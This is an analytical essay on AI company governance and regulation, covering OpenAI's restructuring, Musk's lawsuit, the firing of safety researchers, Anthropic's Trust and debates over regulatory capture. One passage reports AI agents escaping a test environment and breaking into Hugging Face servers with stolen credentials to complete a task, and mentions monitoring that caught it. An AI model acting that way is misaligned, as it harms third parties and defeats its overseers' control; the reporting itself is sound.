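State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI could not ignore these two as it might have ignored the experts. In May 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and in October it completed the restructuring on revised terms. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It received about 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft received about 27 percent. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release, and on safety questions the company's directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' returns. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their returns.

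These terms are much better than those OpenAI first proposed, but they do little about the weakness exposed in 2023. The Foundation can replace the company's board, much as the nonprofit could fire Altman, but if it tried, it would face pressure from the same staff and investors, with far more money at stake. It may also never try, because nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed, so they were mostly supervising themselves.

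The episode counts somewhat in favour of governments. The two attorneys general had no special expertise in AI and no AI statute to enforce, but they used their old powers over charities to obtain commitments that OpenAI had not offered on its own. Few other AI companies began as charities, though, so the attorneys general could not do the same to most of OpenAI's rivals.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk wanted the defendants to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion, and he asked the court to remove both men and undo the for-profit conversion (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that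 Musk had known its plans and was suing because he couldn't have the company for himself. Musk had launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

Altman testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). This principle is good and applies to Altman as much as to Musk. Both men wanted to be chief executive in the early years, and Altman got the job.

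Musk's lawyers challenged Altman's honesty. Altman said he believed he was trustworthy and, when asked whether business associates had called him a liar, said he had heard people say that, Ruwitch reported. The jury also heard Toner and McCauley explain why they had voted to dismiss him. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Nine years earlier, he and Sutskever had admitted that the prospect of money was clouding their judgment about control.

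On 18 May the nine jurors found unanimously, after about two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late, so none of this testimony decided the case. The jury was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, could have decided otherwise, but she adopted its finding and dismissed the claims the same day. Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known about the conduct he complained of as far back as 2021, according to Capital Brief.

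The verdict form covered only timing, as The Decoder (2026) pointed out, so the jury never considered whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. Even a ruling on that question would have concerned promises and property, and no one had asked the court to decide whether Altman, Musk or anybody else was fit to control AGI.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His chances look poor, because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported this one, according to Fortune (2026). Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said such rulings on time limits can be appealed only in very rare circumstances. There was no sign of a decision on appeal by early December 2026.

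The trial put much evidence on the public record but did not restrain anyone. A court can act only if someone entitled to sue does so in time, and this suit came from a business rival who had once sought control of OpenAI himself.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

When a board is weak, the company's safety staff and the outsiders they talk to become more important. OpenAI has had trouble keeping its safety staff. Jan Leike, who led a team studying how to control superintelligence, left in May 2024, and the team dissolved. Its apparent successor disbanded in February 2026. In August OpenAI broke up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The work may have continued in other teams, but the reorganisation leaves fewer senior people whose main job is to object.

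The preparedness team's break-up came soon after the kind of accident it was meant to anticipate. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Chan (2026) writes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the agents used stolen credentials and were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI's agents have also got into government websites.

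About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details. It said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

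The three researchers give a different account. Korbak, whose job involved communicating with METR, said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had done so. Wang said OpenAI accused her of looking at an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking to the press and said the dismissals were making other employees afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end or restrict METR's access.

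According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), it was reported later in the month that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

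Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to guard the details of its models, which thieves and foreign governments would want, and a company may reasonably worry when employees who know those details use disappearing messages. But many people use such messages for ordinary privacy, and OpenAI has shown the public no evidence of a leak.

The damage to OpenAI's internal checks may not depend much on who is right. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are safe, so cautious employees will have fewer of them. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining which rules the three had broken, perhaps to an independent reviewer if the details are too sensitive to publish.

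Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the researchers had shared and why it justified firing them. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, it is more worrying than the dismissals, because staff raised a valid concern with the people who could act on it, and those people put the release schedule first.

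OpenAI responded seriously after the accident. It invited an outside investigation and, according to the Democrats' letter, paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also announced, as Constantin notes, that new monitoring software flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the incident. That is encouraging, although engineers can more easily catch an accident they have already studied than one they haven't seen.

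The Democrats want the pause to continue until independent oversight exists. They asked for answers by 13 November, but a letter from 20 members cannot force a company to reply or to stop training a model.

### Is OpenAI a special case?

A defender of the AI companies can reasonably answer that one company's quarrels don't prove every developer unfit. OpenAI had unusually ambitious founders and an unusual structure, and much of what the public knows about its early years comes from a lawsuit. Nobody has published the private emails of Google's executives about who should control AGI, and they might be more or less reassuring than OpenAI's.

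The doubts about Altman's candour are therefore weak evidence about anyone else. Some of OpenAI's other problems are more likely to recur at other companies, because any leading developer needs enormous sums from investors, pays its staff partly in shares and can release its models sooner by testing them less. Each of these makes it harder for a board or an employee to say no. Altman and Brockman now propose that AI companies agree on limits to their models' capabilities, which suggests that they don't want to rely on each company's self-restraint.

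Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has tried a different safeguard. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect some of the company's directors and choose their own successors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the Trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors in early October. Ordinary shareholders had elected two, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, and preferred shareholders had elected one.

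The Trust lets outsiders choose most of the board, but a vacancy in one of its four seats weakened this check on management. The board had three Trust directors and three others, and the chief executive, Amodei, breaks ties. Until someone filled the seat, the Trust's directors could not outvote the rest of the board if Amodei disagreed with them.

The Trust's position changed again when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the registration documents that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company until enough of them leave, when the Trust will take charge. Until then, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks competent to handle ordinary corporate governance but not AI safety.

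Little is known about how well the Trust has worked. It has appointed directors with long business experience, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Its directors are not publicly known to have stopped anything Amodei wanted to do, perhaps because they never had reason to or because they couldn't. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, so outsiders can't check how easily shareholders could dissolve it. The Trust must now also contend with public investors, whom Anthropic will spend several years asking for patience, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

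Anthropic's arrangement has the advantage of being more orderly, since its founders and employees could overrule the Trust with a vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to wreck the company to overrule its board. But in a dispute like the one in 2023, Anthropic's founders and employees would still win, as OpenAI's staff did.

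## The essay "AI Regulation Is Unsafe" and its critics

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok accepts that AI companies put the world at risk but argues against giving governments more influence over them. He thinks officials would make the most dangerous uses of AI worse and hold back the beneficial ones. The essay appeared in April 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many readers fear that AI could cause human extinction. Several of them replied that they shared his low opinion of regulators but wanted regulation anyway.

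### Tabarrok's argument

Tabarrok describes a government as thousands of people looking after their own interests under loose constraints. They gain from quick results, beating rival governments and doing favours for small, well-organised groups. Most of the damage from a global catastrophe would fall on foreigners and future generations, who can't vote the government out. He therefore expects officials to neglect the risk, as they have neglected public debt and climate change.

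Debt is a poor comparison if the catastrophe is near, because extinction would kill a government's own voters. A 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 3.4 million expected deaths in the United States alone, which is reason enough for an American official to act, even one who cares nothing for foreigners or later generations. Seth Herd, a LessWrong reader, added that officials have children too, and that very few officials yet understood the argument. The essay's premise is strongest for dangers that voters expect to be decades away.

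Officials also want AI for themselves. Tabarrok expects armies and police forces to keep using it whatever rules apply to private companies, much as governments built nuclear arsenals while restricting civilian nuclear power. Regulation might then slow AI as a whole but leave its worst uses further ahead of the rest. This is a real danger, but governments can militarise AI without regulating companies, so it counts against regulation only if regulation makes it worse. Regulation might even reduce the danger, because armies that adapt commercial models would have to wait longer for better ones.

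"AI Regulation Is Unsafe" predicts that organised interests will shape any rules politicians do make. It quotes an account of a Senate hearing on AI at which Amy Klobuchar asked about royalties for local news organisations and Marsha Blackburn asked about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Publishers and musicians know what they stand to lose and can pay lobbyists.

Safety advocates hope to overcome these incentives by persuading officials. Tabarrok replies that officials will use any new powers, or new fears, for their own purposes. At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

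Tabarrok's main example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires US federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The environmental movement won this law and others in the 1970s, and he thinks AI safety lobbyists could hardly hope to do better. But he says NEPA now makes it harder to cut carbon emissions, because it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail. Shell can also handle the paperwork more easily than a clean-fuel start-up.

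NEPA shows that a law can end up working against the cause that produced it, but one law can't show how often this happens. Bans on leaded petrol and on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer mostly did what environmentalists wanted. The difference may be that NEPA prescribes a procedure, and anyone who dislikes a wind farm can demand that officials follow every step, whereas a ban on lead in petrol is hard to use for any other purpose. If so, safety advocates should be warier of a general permit for building AI than of a rule against one dangerous capability. In a later exchange, Tabarrok granted that many of them do ask for narrow rules, but warned that they still spread a fear of AI that other people can use to justify bad policies.

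### Capture and government failure

Much of the worry about organised interests goes back to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, held that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. People now call this idea "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in the article.

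Stigler's explanation is based on what each side has to gain. An industry may make billions from a favourable rule, so it pays for lobbyists and campaign contributions. The same rule costs each voter only a little, so learning about it isn't worth the effort. A politician who refuses the favour therefore angers the industry and wins little gratitude from voters. In Stigler's example, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. The refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. For the same reason, he expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter it.

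Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. These factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. A second test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker support, and more than half of its results were statistically insignificant. This is decent evidence that interests influence rules, but it falls well short of showing that industries control their regulators. A reassessment at ProMarket fifty years later says that Stigler "overclaims".

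AI fits the theory in at least one respect. Altman called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "a great analogy" for the agency that AI needed, as Mangu-Ward (2024) recounts in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*. An established company that wanted to keep out competitors would ask for a licensing agency, but someone who sincerely feared AI might ask for one too, so the request doesn't reveal Altman's motive.

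Stigler thought small firms could also benefit from regulation, because they have political influence out of proportion to their sales. The oil quotas, for example, gave the smallest refineries 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. Safety rules often favour large companies instead, because they can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more sales. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the American financial reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer but drove many smaller ones out of the market. Sam Peltzman, the economist whose views the post describes, concludes that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. An AI safety rule could likewise help prevent a disaster while entrenching three companies.

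Agencies can also fail without any industry corrupting them. Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, explained how in *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"* (1978). A company that wastes money loses customers, but an agency is funded by taxes, usually has no competitor and produces something hard to measure. Its managers set internal targets, which Wolf calls "internalities", and these can drift from the agency's purpose. He quotes an instruction in which a head of the US Navy pressed commanders to meet a spending target that had just risen by more than $400 million, because he feared that spending too little would mean a smaller budget the next year.

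An AI safety agency would be very vulnerable to this problem, since nobody can count the catastrophes it has prevented. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, another LessWrong post, imagines the result in a short story. An engineer fears that a new model has unexplored dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to work only on its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, because the agency's outdated rules require it. The post presents this more as an illustration than a prediction, but it describes how rules could raise the risk by using up the time of people who would otherwise look for real dangers.

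Wolf adds that politicians earn credit for publicising a problem and passing a law, but much less for making the law work, and that they discount the future more heavily than society does. These premises are close to Tabarrok's, but Wolf's conclusion is more cautious. He argues that a market failure is never sufficient reason for the government to step in, because the government might do worse. Whether it would is "in general, indeterminate", so each case has to be studied. He also thinks Stigler went too far, because although industries often take over an agency once it is running, its founders usually had to argue that the market was failing or unfair.

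Harold Demsetz's warning against comparing real institutions with ideal ones leads to the same conclusion. Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) explains that Demsetz was criticizing a paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow about how markets allocate resources to invention.

An opponent of regulation can make the mistake that Demsetz saw in critics of markets, by finding a gap between real regulators and ideal ones and assuming that unregulated companies would do better. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, says that Demsetz himself claimed to compare institutions in an earlier paper on property rights but analysed only one. Tabarrok does better, since he admits that private incentives are "far from perfect". But he says supporters of regulation need a reason to believe that governments can reliably improve those incentives, and he doesn't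 ask for a similar reason to believe that companies will manage without regulation. Requiring reliable improvement is also too strict a test, because an unreliable regulator might still be worth having.

### The argument from plain incompetence

A simpler argument had appeared on LessWrong by July 2023. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* rests on the claims that governments are "basically incompetent" and that politicians serve special interests. It predicts that companies will pass off dangerous new models as slightly improved old ones to avoid costly approval, and cites Boeing's 737 MAX airliner as a precedent.

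The prediction is believable, but it describes rules that don't work. A disguised model is no more dangerous than it would be without an approval process, unless approval makes people less careful. One reader asked whether the post had mentioned any way regulation would be worse than no regulation, and it is hard to find one. The post even says a free-for-all would probably be worse in areas such as public health and finance, where it says governments do poorly.

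Other readers argued that clumsy rules might help by slowing development, and that one good rule among many useless ones could matter enormously. But delay doesn't always make AI safer. A commenter at Overcoming Bias pointed out that rules may slow conscientious researchers more than careless ones, who pay less attention to them.

Mangu-Ward, who edits the libertarian magazine Reason, asks why anyone would expect politicians to see the way forward for AI when the best technologists are struggling to. Politicians probably won't see it, but that is a poor reason to leave the matter to the technologists, who by her own account are also struggling.

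One reply to *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* argues that regulatory capture is a problem only because people trust the industry less than they trust the government. So someone who objects that companies will end up controlling their regulator can't comfortably conclude that companies should control themselves. The objection still has some force, because a captured regulator gives a company the state's power to exclude competitors.

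### Would having no rules be worse?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, complained that Tabarrok was telling advocates of regulation something they already knew. He said they expect regulation to often go wrong, and want to try it because they think things would go even worse without it. He asked what Tabarrok thought would happen if nobody regulated AGI. Kokotajlo had considered regulatory capture the most likely outcome, and he said disillusionment about it was part of why he left OpenAI.

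Kokotajlo supports only some kinds of regulation. At a minimum, he would make companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret. They would also have to publish their reasons for believing that their AI has the goals and limits they intended. His most ambitious proposal is a single United Nations project for all AGI research. Disclosure requires little of officials, because the companies do the explaining and outside experts can judge the explanations. A pause also takes less skill to run than a licensing system, and he thinks companies would find it harder to corrupt, although a government would need more force to impose it.

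*How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* argues that modest rules would probably reduce the risk of misaligned AI only slightly. It argues that published safety tests and legal protection for whistleblowers would be more valuable, because they would make frightening behaviour more likely to come to light in time for governments to react.

Critics of a bill also have to consider which law they would get instead. LawAI argues that objections to California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, two bills on large-scale AI risks, may be correct and still not justify opposing them. It considers both far better than the average AI bill, and if such bills fail, the likely result is a worse law or none. Tabarrok might welcome no law, but the prospect of a worse one should trouble him, since his own account of the Senate suggests that politicians will write a bad one if nobody offers them something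 narrower.

### Are companies any less short-sighted?

LessWrong reader cousin_it asked why anyone who thinks governments can't think beyond the next election would entrust humanity's survival to firms that care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that firms handle costs over time better than governments do, because the price of an asset reflects its future earnings. In his example, a farmer about to retire still looks after his soil because exhausting it would lower the price of his farm, while a politician about to leave office lacks that incentive because he has nothing to sell.

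This is a good answer to the charge of short-sightedness, and investors have put enormous sums into AI companies whose profits lie mostly in the future. But it applies only to damage to the owner's own property, such as the farmer's soil. If he poisons a river, the people downstream suffer and the price of his farm may hardly change. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Suppose a risky step would raise an AI company's value by 5 percent but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Shareholders who cared only about money would expect to gain about 4 percent (0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04), because the share price reflects the loss of the company and none of the other losses. Tabarrok concedes that firms' incentives are very misaligned in important ways, and says the question is whether anyone can rely on government to improve them.

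cousin_it also thought that the point about politicians proved too much. If representatives followed only their own interests, they would obey the highest bidder as soon as they won office, and democracy would be pointless. It works to the extent that voters choose people who represent their interests, and those interests reach beyond the next election.

### Could regulation itself cause a catastrophe?

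Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave a stronger version of Tabarrok's argument in reply to Kokotajlo. He wrote that people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent had been natural allies of those who put it above 80 percent. But he thought the rules that would satisfy the more worried group had a significant chance of causing one. Those rules might lead to totalitarianism, or governments might do worse at alignment than companies would have. He wasn't sure how high the chance was, and complained that advocates of regulation had written very little about it.

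Ngo also rejected the idea that a desperate situation justifies a risky remedy. He quoted the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who advises people who think everything is doomed to try not to mess anything up. If they are right, humanity probably loses anyway. Their best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case they shouldn't take large risks on everyone's behalf. Kokotajlo answered that the same reasoning would forbid surgery on a patient who seems likely to die without it. That is a fair reply to the general principle, but surgeons usually agree on the diagnosis before they operate, while people who estimate the risk at 10 percent and at 80 percent still disagree about the diagnosis.

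Kokotajlo asked which rules Ngo had in mind. The answer matters a great deal, because a worldwide ban that inspectors enforced in every data centre would need powers a tyrant would want, whereas a duty to publish test results would need hardly any. Worse alignment work is mainly a danger if governments take over development, but regulation doesn't require that, and governments could take over without regulating first. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a different danger, in which the United States shuts down its AI companies and the research moves within a few years to countries that care less about safety.

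In the argument about tyranny, a reader called Rudi C wrote that human extinction would be preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state, and that people pushing for totalitarianism had never lived under it. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that he had arguably lived under it, and that his parents definitely had. He thinks AGI itself increases the risk of totalitarianism, and he supports a pause partly to gain time to deal with that risk.

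Wei Dai's point agrees with Forethought's account of coups, which applies whether or not AI companies are regulated, so the risk of tyranny is an argument both for and against regulation. Rudi C answered that the politically likely pause was a selective one that would let centralised powers carry on, and that closed AGI development would almost surely end in tyranny. Kokotajlo shared the worry that the biggest companies would escape the rules, but said that most advocates wanted a pause to bind those companies in particular. A pause that bound every company but exempted the armed forces would still make a coup easier, and governments would probably find that kind of pause most convenient.

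### What a year's delay has to gain

Delay can do harm even if nobody abuses the rules. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate over Tabarrok's essay, argued that regulation that delayed AI for a long time could cause the premature deaths of people now alive, including friends and family. Before the pandemic, about 0.7 percent of people died each year, which would be about 56 million in a population of 8 billion. He therefore proposed that a one-year pause would be worthwhile only if it raised humanity's chance of survival by at least 0.7 percentage points.

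Kokotajlo accepted this figure for people who mainly want to help those alive today. He guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten points and provide roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10 percent, which left little room for an improvement that large. He thought a pause could plausibly meet the 0.7-point threshold but was sceptical of the explanations he had heard for how it would help.

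A pause is harder to justify when the total risk is small. To break even, a one-year pause has to remove 7 percent of the risk if the total is 10 percent (0.7 ÷ 10), but 35 percent of it if the total is 2 percent. Barnett's figure of 0.7 percentage points also assumes that AI would eventually prevent nearly all deaths. If it prevented only half of them, the required reduction would fall to 0.35 points. Anyone who also cares about people not yet born should require a much smaller reduction, because extinction would prevent those people from ever living, while a year's delay would hardly affect them.

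### A worked comparison

Made-up numbers can show how much a regulator's incompetence matters. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe without rules, *c* the share of that risk a competent regulator would remove, *p* the chance that the regulator is competent, and *h* the risk that a bungled regime would add. The expected reduction in risk is then

*p × c × r − (1 − p) × h*

Suppose that the risk without rules is 10 percent, and that a competent regulator would cut it by 3 percentage points while an incompetent one would raise it by 1 point. If the chance of competence is 30 percent, the expected benefit is 0.9 points and the expected harm is 0.7 points. Regulation would then lower the expected risk by 0.2 points, even though the regulator will probably fail.

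If the risk without rules is 2 percent, the expected gain falls to 0.18 points while the expected harm stays at 0.7, so regulation does more harm than good. Gain and harm are equal at a starting risk of about 7.8 percent. At 80 percent the expected gain is 7.2 points, more than ten times the harm, which helps explain why the most worried people can agree with Tabarrok about governments and still want rules. Ngo's fears weaken the case for regulation. If a bungled regime adds 2 points, the expected harm is 1.4, which exceeds the expected gain even at a starting risk of 10 percent.

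The reversal at 2 percent depends on the harm staying the same when the danger from AI is smaller. That makes sense for tyranny, but the harm from wasting safety researchers' time should shrink with the danger they are working on. If bungling raised the risk by a tenth of its starting level, the expected harm at 2 percent would be 0.14 points, and regulation would still do slightly more good than harm. The calculation also leaves out delay. By Barnett's estimate, a delay of about three and a half months would cancel the 0.2-point advantage in the original example.

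Ineptitude lowers *p*, which can be enough to make regulation not worthwhile. At a starting risk of 10 percent, this happens once the chance of competence falls below 25 percent, but only because bungled rules do harm in the example. If they merely failed, even a regulator with a 5 percent chance of competence would reduce the expected risk a little, and the remaining objections would be compliance costs and delay. To show that regulation would make AI more dangerous, a critic therefore has to explain how it would do damage and roughly how much, and compare that with the danger of leaving the companies alone. Tabarrok and Ngo both offer such explanations, but neither follows from officials being slow or ignorant, and a lasting tyranny would require considerable competence.

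Government ineptitude is a better argument about which rules to choose than about whether to regulate at all. A government that doubts its own officials should prefer rules that need little expert judgement and do little damage if they fail. By that standard, requiring companies to publish their test results is better than setting up a licensing agency, which could approve a dangerous model by mistake and keep a safer competitor out of the market.

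## What nuclear, drug and aviation regulators show

No agency has supervised a superintelligence, so people who call governments too inept to regulate AI are reasoning from other industries. They usually cite nuclear power and medicine, while defenders of regulation prefer aviation. All three records are mixed, and the differences between them help predict how well an AI regulator would do.

### Nuclear power

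The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects reactors. Its critics say it suppressed a safe source of energy, and they are right about the safety. Our World in Data, a research site, estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour from accidents and pollution, and coal about 25. A large reactor generates roughly 8 terawatt-hours a year, so by that estimate a coal plant built in its place would kill about 200 people a year.

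The NRC's licensing record looks bad. American Action Forum, a think tank, counts only two reactors that began operating in nearly 40 years under the process that the NRC reformed in 2026. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its application, and the NRC's technical review then took about three and a half years.

But the small number of finished reactors doesn't show that the NRC was refusing licences, because utilities obtained licences for several reactors they never built. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) describes the only two American projects to start construction between the 1990s and 2020. The NRC licensed both, but the owners of one, in South Carolina, abandoned it after spending $9 billion, and the estimated cost of the other, in Georgia, rose from $14 billion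 to $25 billion.

Regulation could still have made reactors too expensive to build, as the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the cost of an American plant multiplied by about 2.15 each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, whereas planners usually assume that a technology gets cheaper with practice. For one standard design, 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and site supervision. A government database from the time listed several causes, including safety rules that changed during construction and forced builders to redo work.

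The researchers could break down the causes in more detail for the containment building, the shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They attribute about 30 percent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with construction, roughly another 30 percent to research and redesign, and most of the rest to worsening performance on building sites. In one set of interviews, workers were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, mainly because tools and materials were missing or crews got in one another's way.

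The 30 percent probably understates the effect of regulation, because some of the redesign was also for safety and constant rule changes lowered morale. But the containment building makes up only a few percent of a plant's cost, so the same shares may not apply to the rest. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* divides the blame among equipment suppliers, subcontractors, the design and management team, and creditors. Its model leaves out regulators, so it can't show that they weren't also to blame. Finland and France have had similar overruns under different regulators, while China, Japan and South Korea have built faster. Regulation was probably a large cause of America's nuclear decline, but the builders also caused much of it.

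The NRC has also been too lenient. In late 2001 its staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the agency let the owner keep the reactor running until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the owner delay the shutdown largely to save it money.

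The government now wants the NRC to move faster. *US Unveils New Reactor Licensing to Streamline Nuclear Buildout* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the NRC adopted review deadlines of 12 and 18 months in May 2025, and in March 2026 introduced its first new licensing framework since 1989. The NRC expects the framework to cut duplicated reviews and let developers complete licensing in stages. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November the NRC also limited its independent committee of safety experts to novel designs and other significant safety questions, partly to meet the deadlines. The committee's chairman supports the change, and experts may add little to the review of a familiar design. But serious accidents are so rare that it could take decades to find out whether the change made reactors less safe.

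### Drugs and COVID-19 tests

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines Americans can buy. In September 1960 a company asked it to approve thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women abroad took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept refusing despite constant pressure from the company because the evidence of safety was inadequate, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 2,500 babies in Germany but only 17 in the United States, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

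Frances Kelsey of the FDA could refuse to approve thalidomide without predicting that it would cause birth defects, because the law required the manufacturer to show that the drug was safe. An AI regulator with the same power wouldn't have to work out how a model might go wrong, but it would have to recognise when a developer's evidence was inadequate.

The FDA was less successful with Vioxx, a painkiller it approved in 1999. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Doctors noticed clusters of thalidomide's effects because they were rare and striking, but a patient whose heart attack was caused by Vioxx looked like any other heart patient. The FDA requires follow-up studies to catch such problems,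 but hundreds of them are behind schedule, according to *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026).

Estimates of what slow drug approval costs vary widely. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* cites the economist Tomas Philipson's estimate that speeding up the development of drugs and medical devices by one to six years would be worth $10 trillion to $49 trillion. That estimate covers all of development, including the companies' own trials. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2025) considered only the FDA's review, and estimated that lengthening it by nine months would delay each drug and eventually reduce the number of new drugs by 2 percent, or about one a year. The FDA's full effect lies between these two measures, because the agency also decides how much evidence the trials must produce.

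Officials have a reason to be too cautious. If they approve a harmful drug, they may have to explain themselves to Congress, but the families of patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know whom to blame. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) tests whether the FDA's standards are too strict by weighing the harm from approving bad drugs against the harm from rejecting good ones. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will appear to work. By the paper's estimates, that threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and for which the best threshold is between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. It is too lax for prostate cancer, for which the best threshold is between 1.2 and 1.5 percent.

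The delay in COVID-19 testing in early 2020 involved both caution and bungling. The FDA authorised the first test on 4 February, a day after receiving a complete application from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Within a week, state and local laboratories reported that the test didn't work properly. The CDC had given the job of developing it to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). The lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. The CDC sent out the kits before finishing its quality checks.

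The FDA authorised no other test until 29 February. It had assumed that dozens of public laboratories were using the CDC's test, and did not learn until 21 February that only seven were. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) explains that the FDA dealt with the organisations developing tests and had little contact with the laboratories using them. Many laboratories didn't know they could apply to use their own tests.

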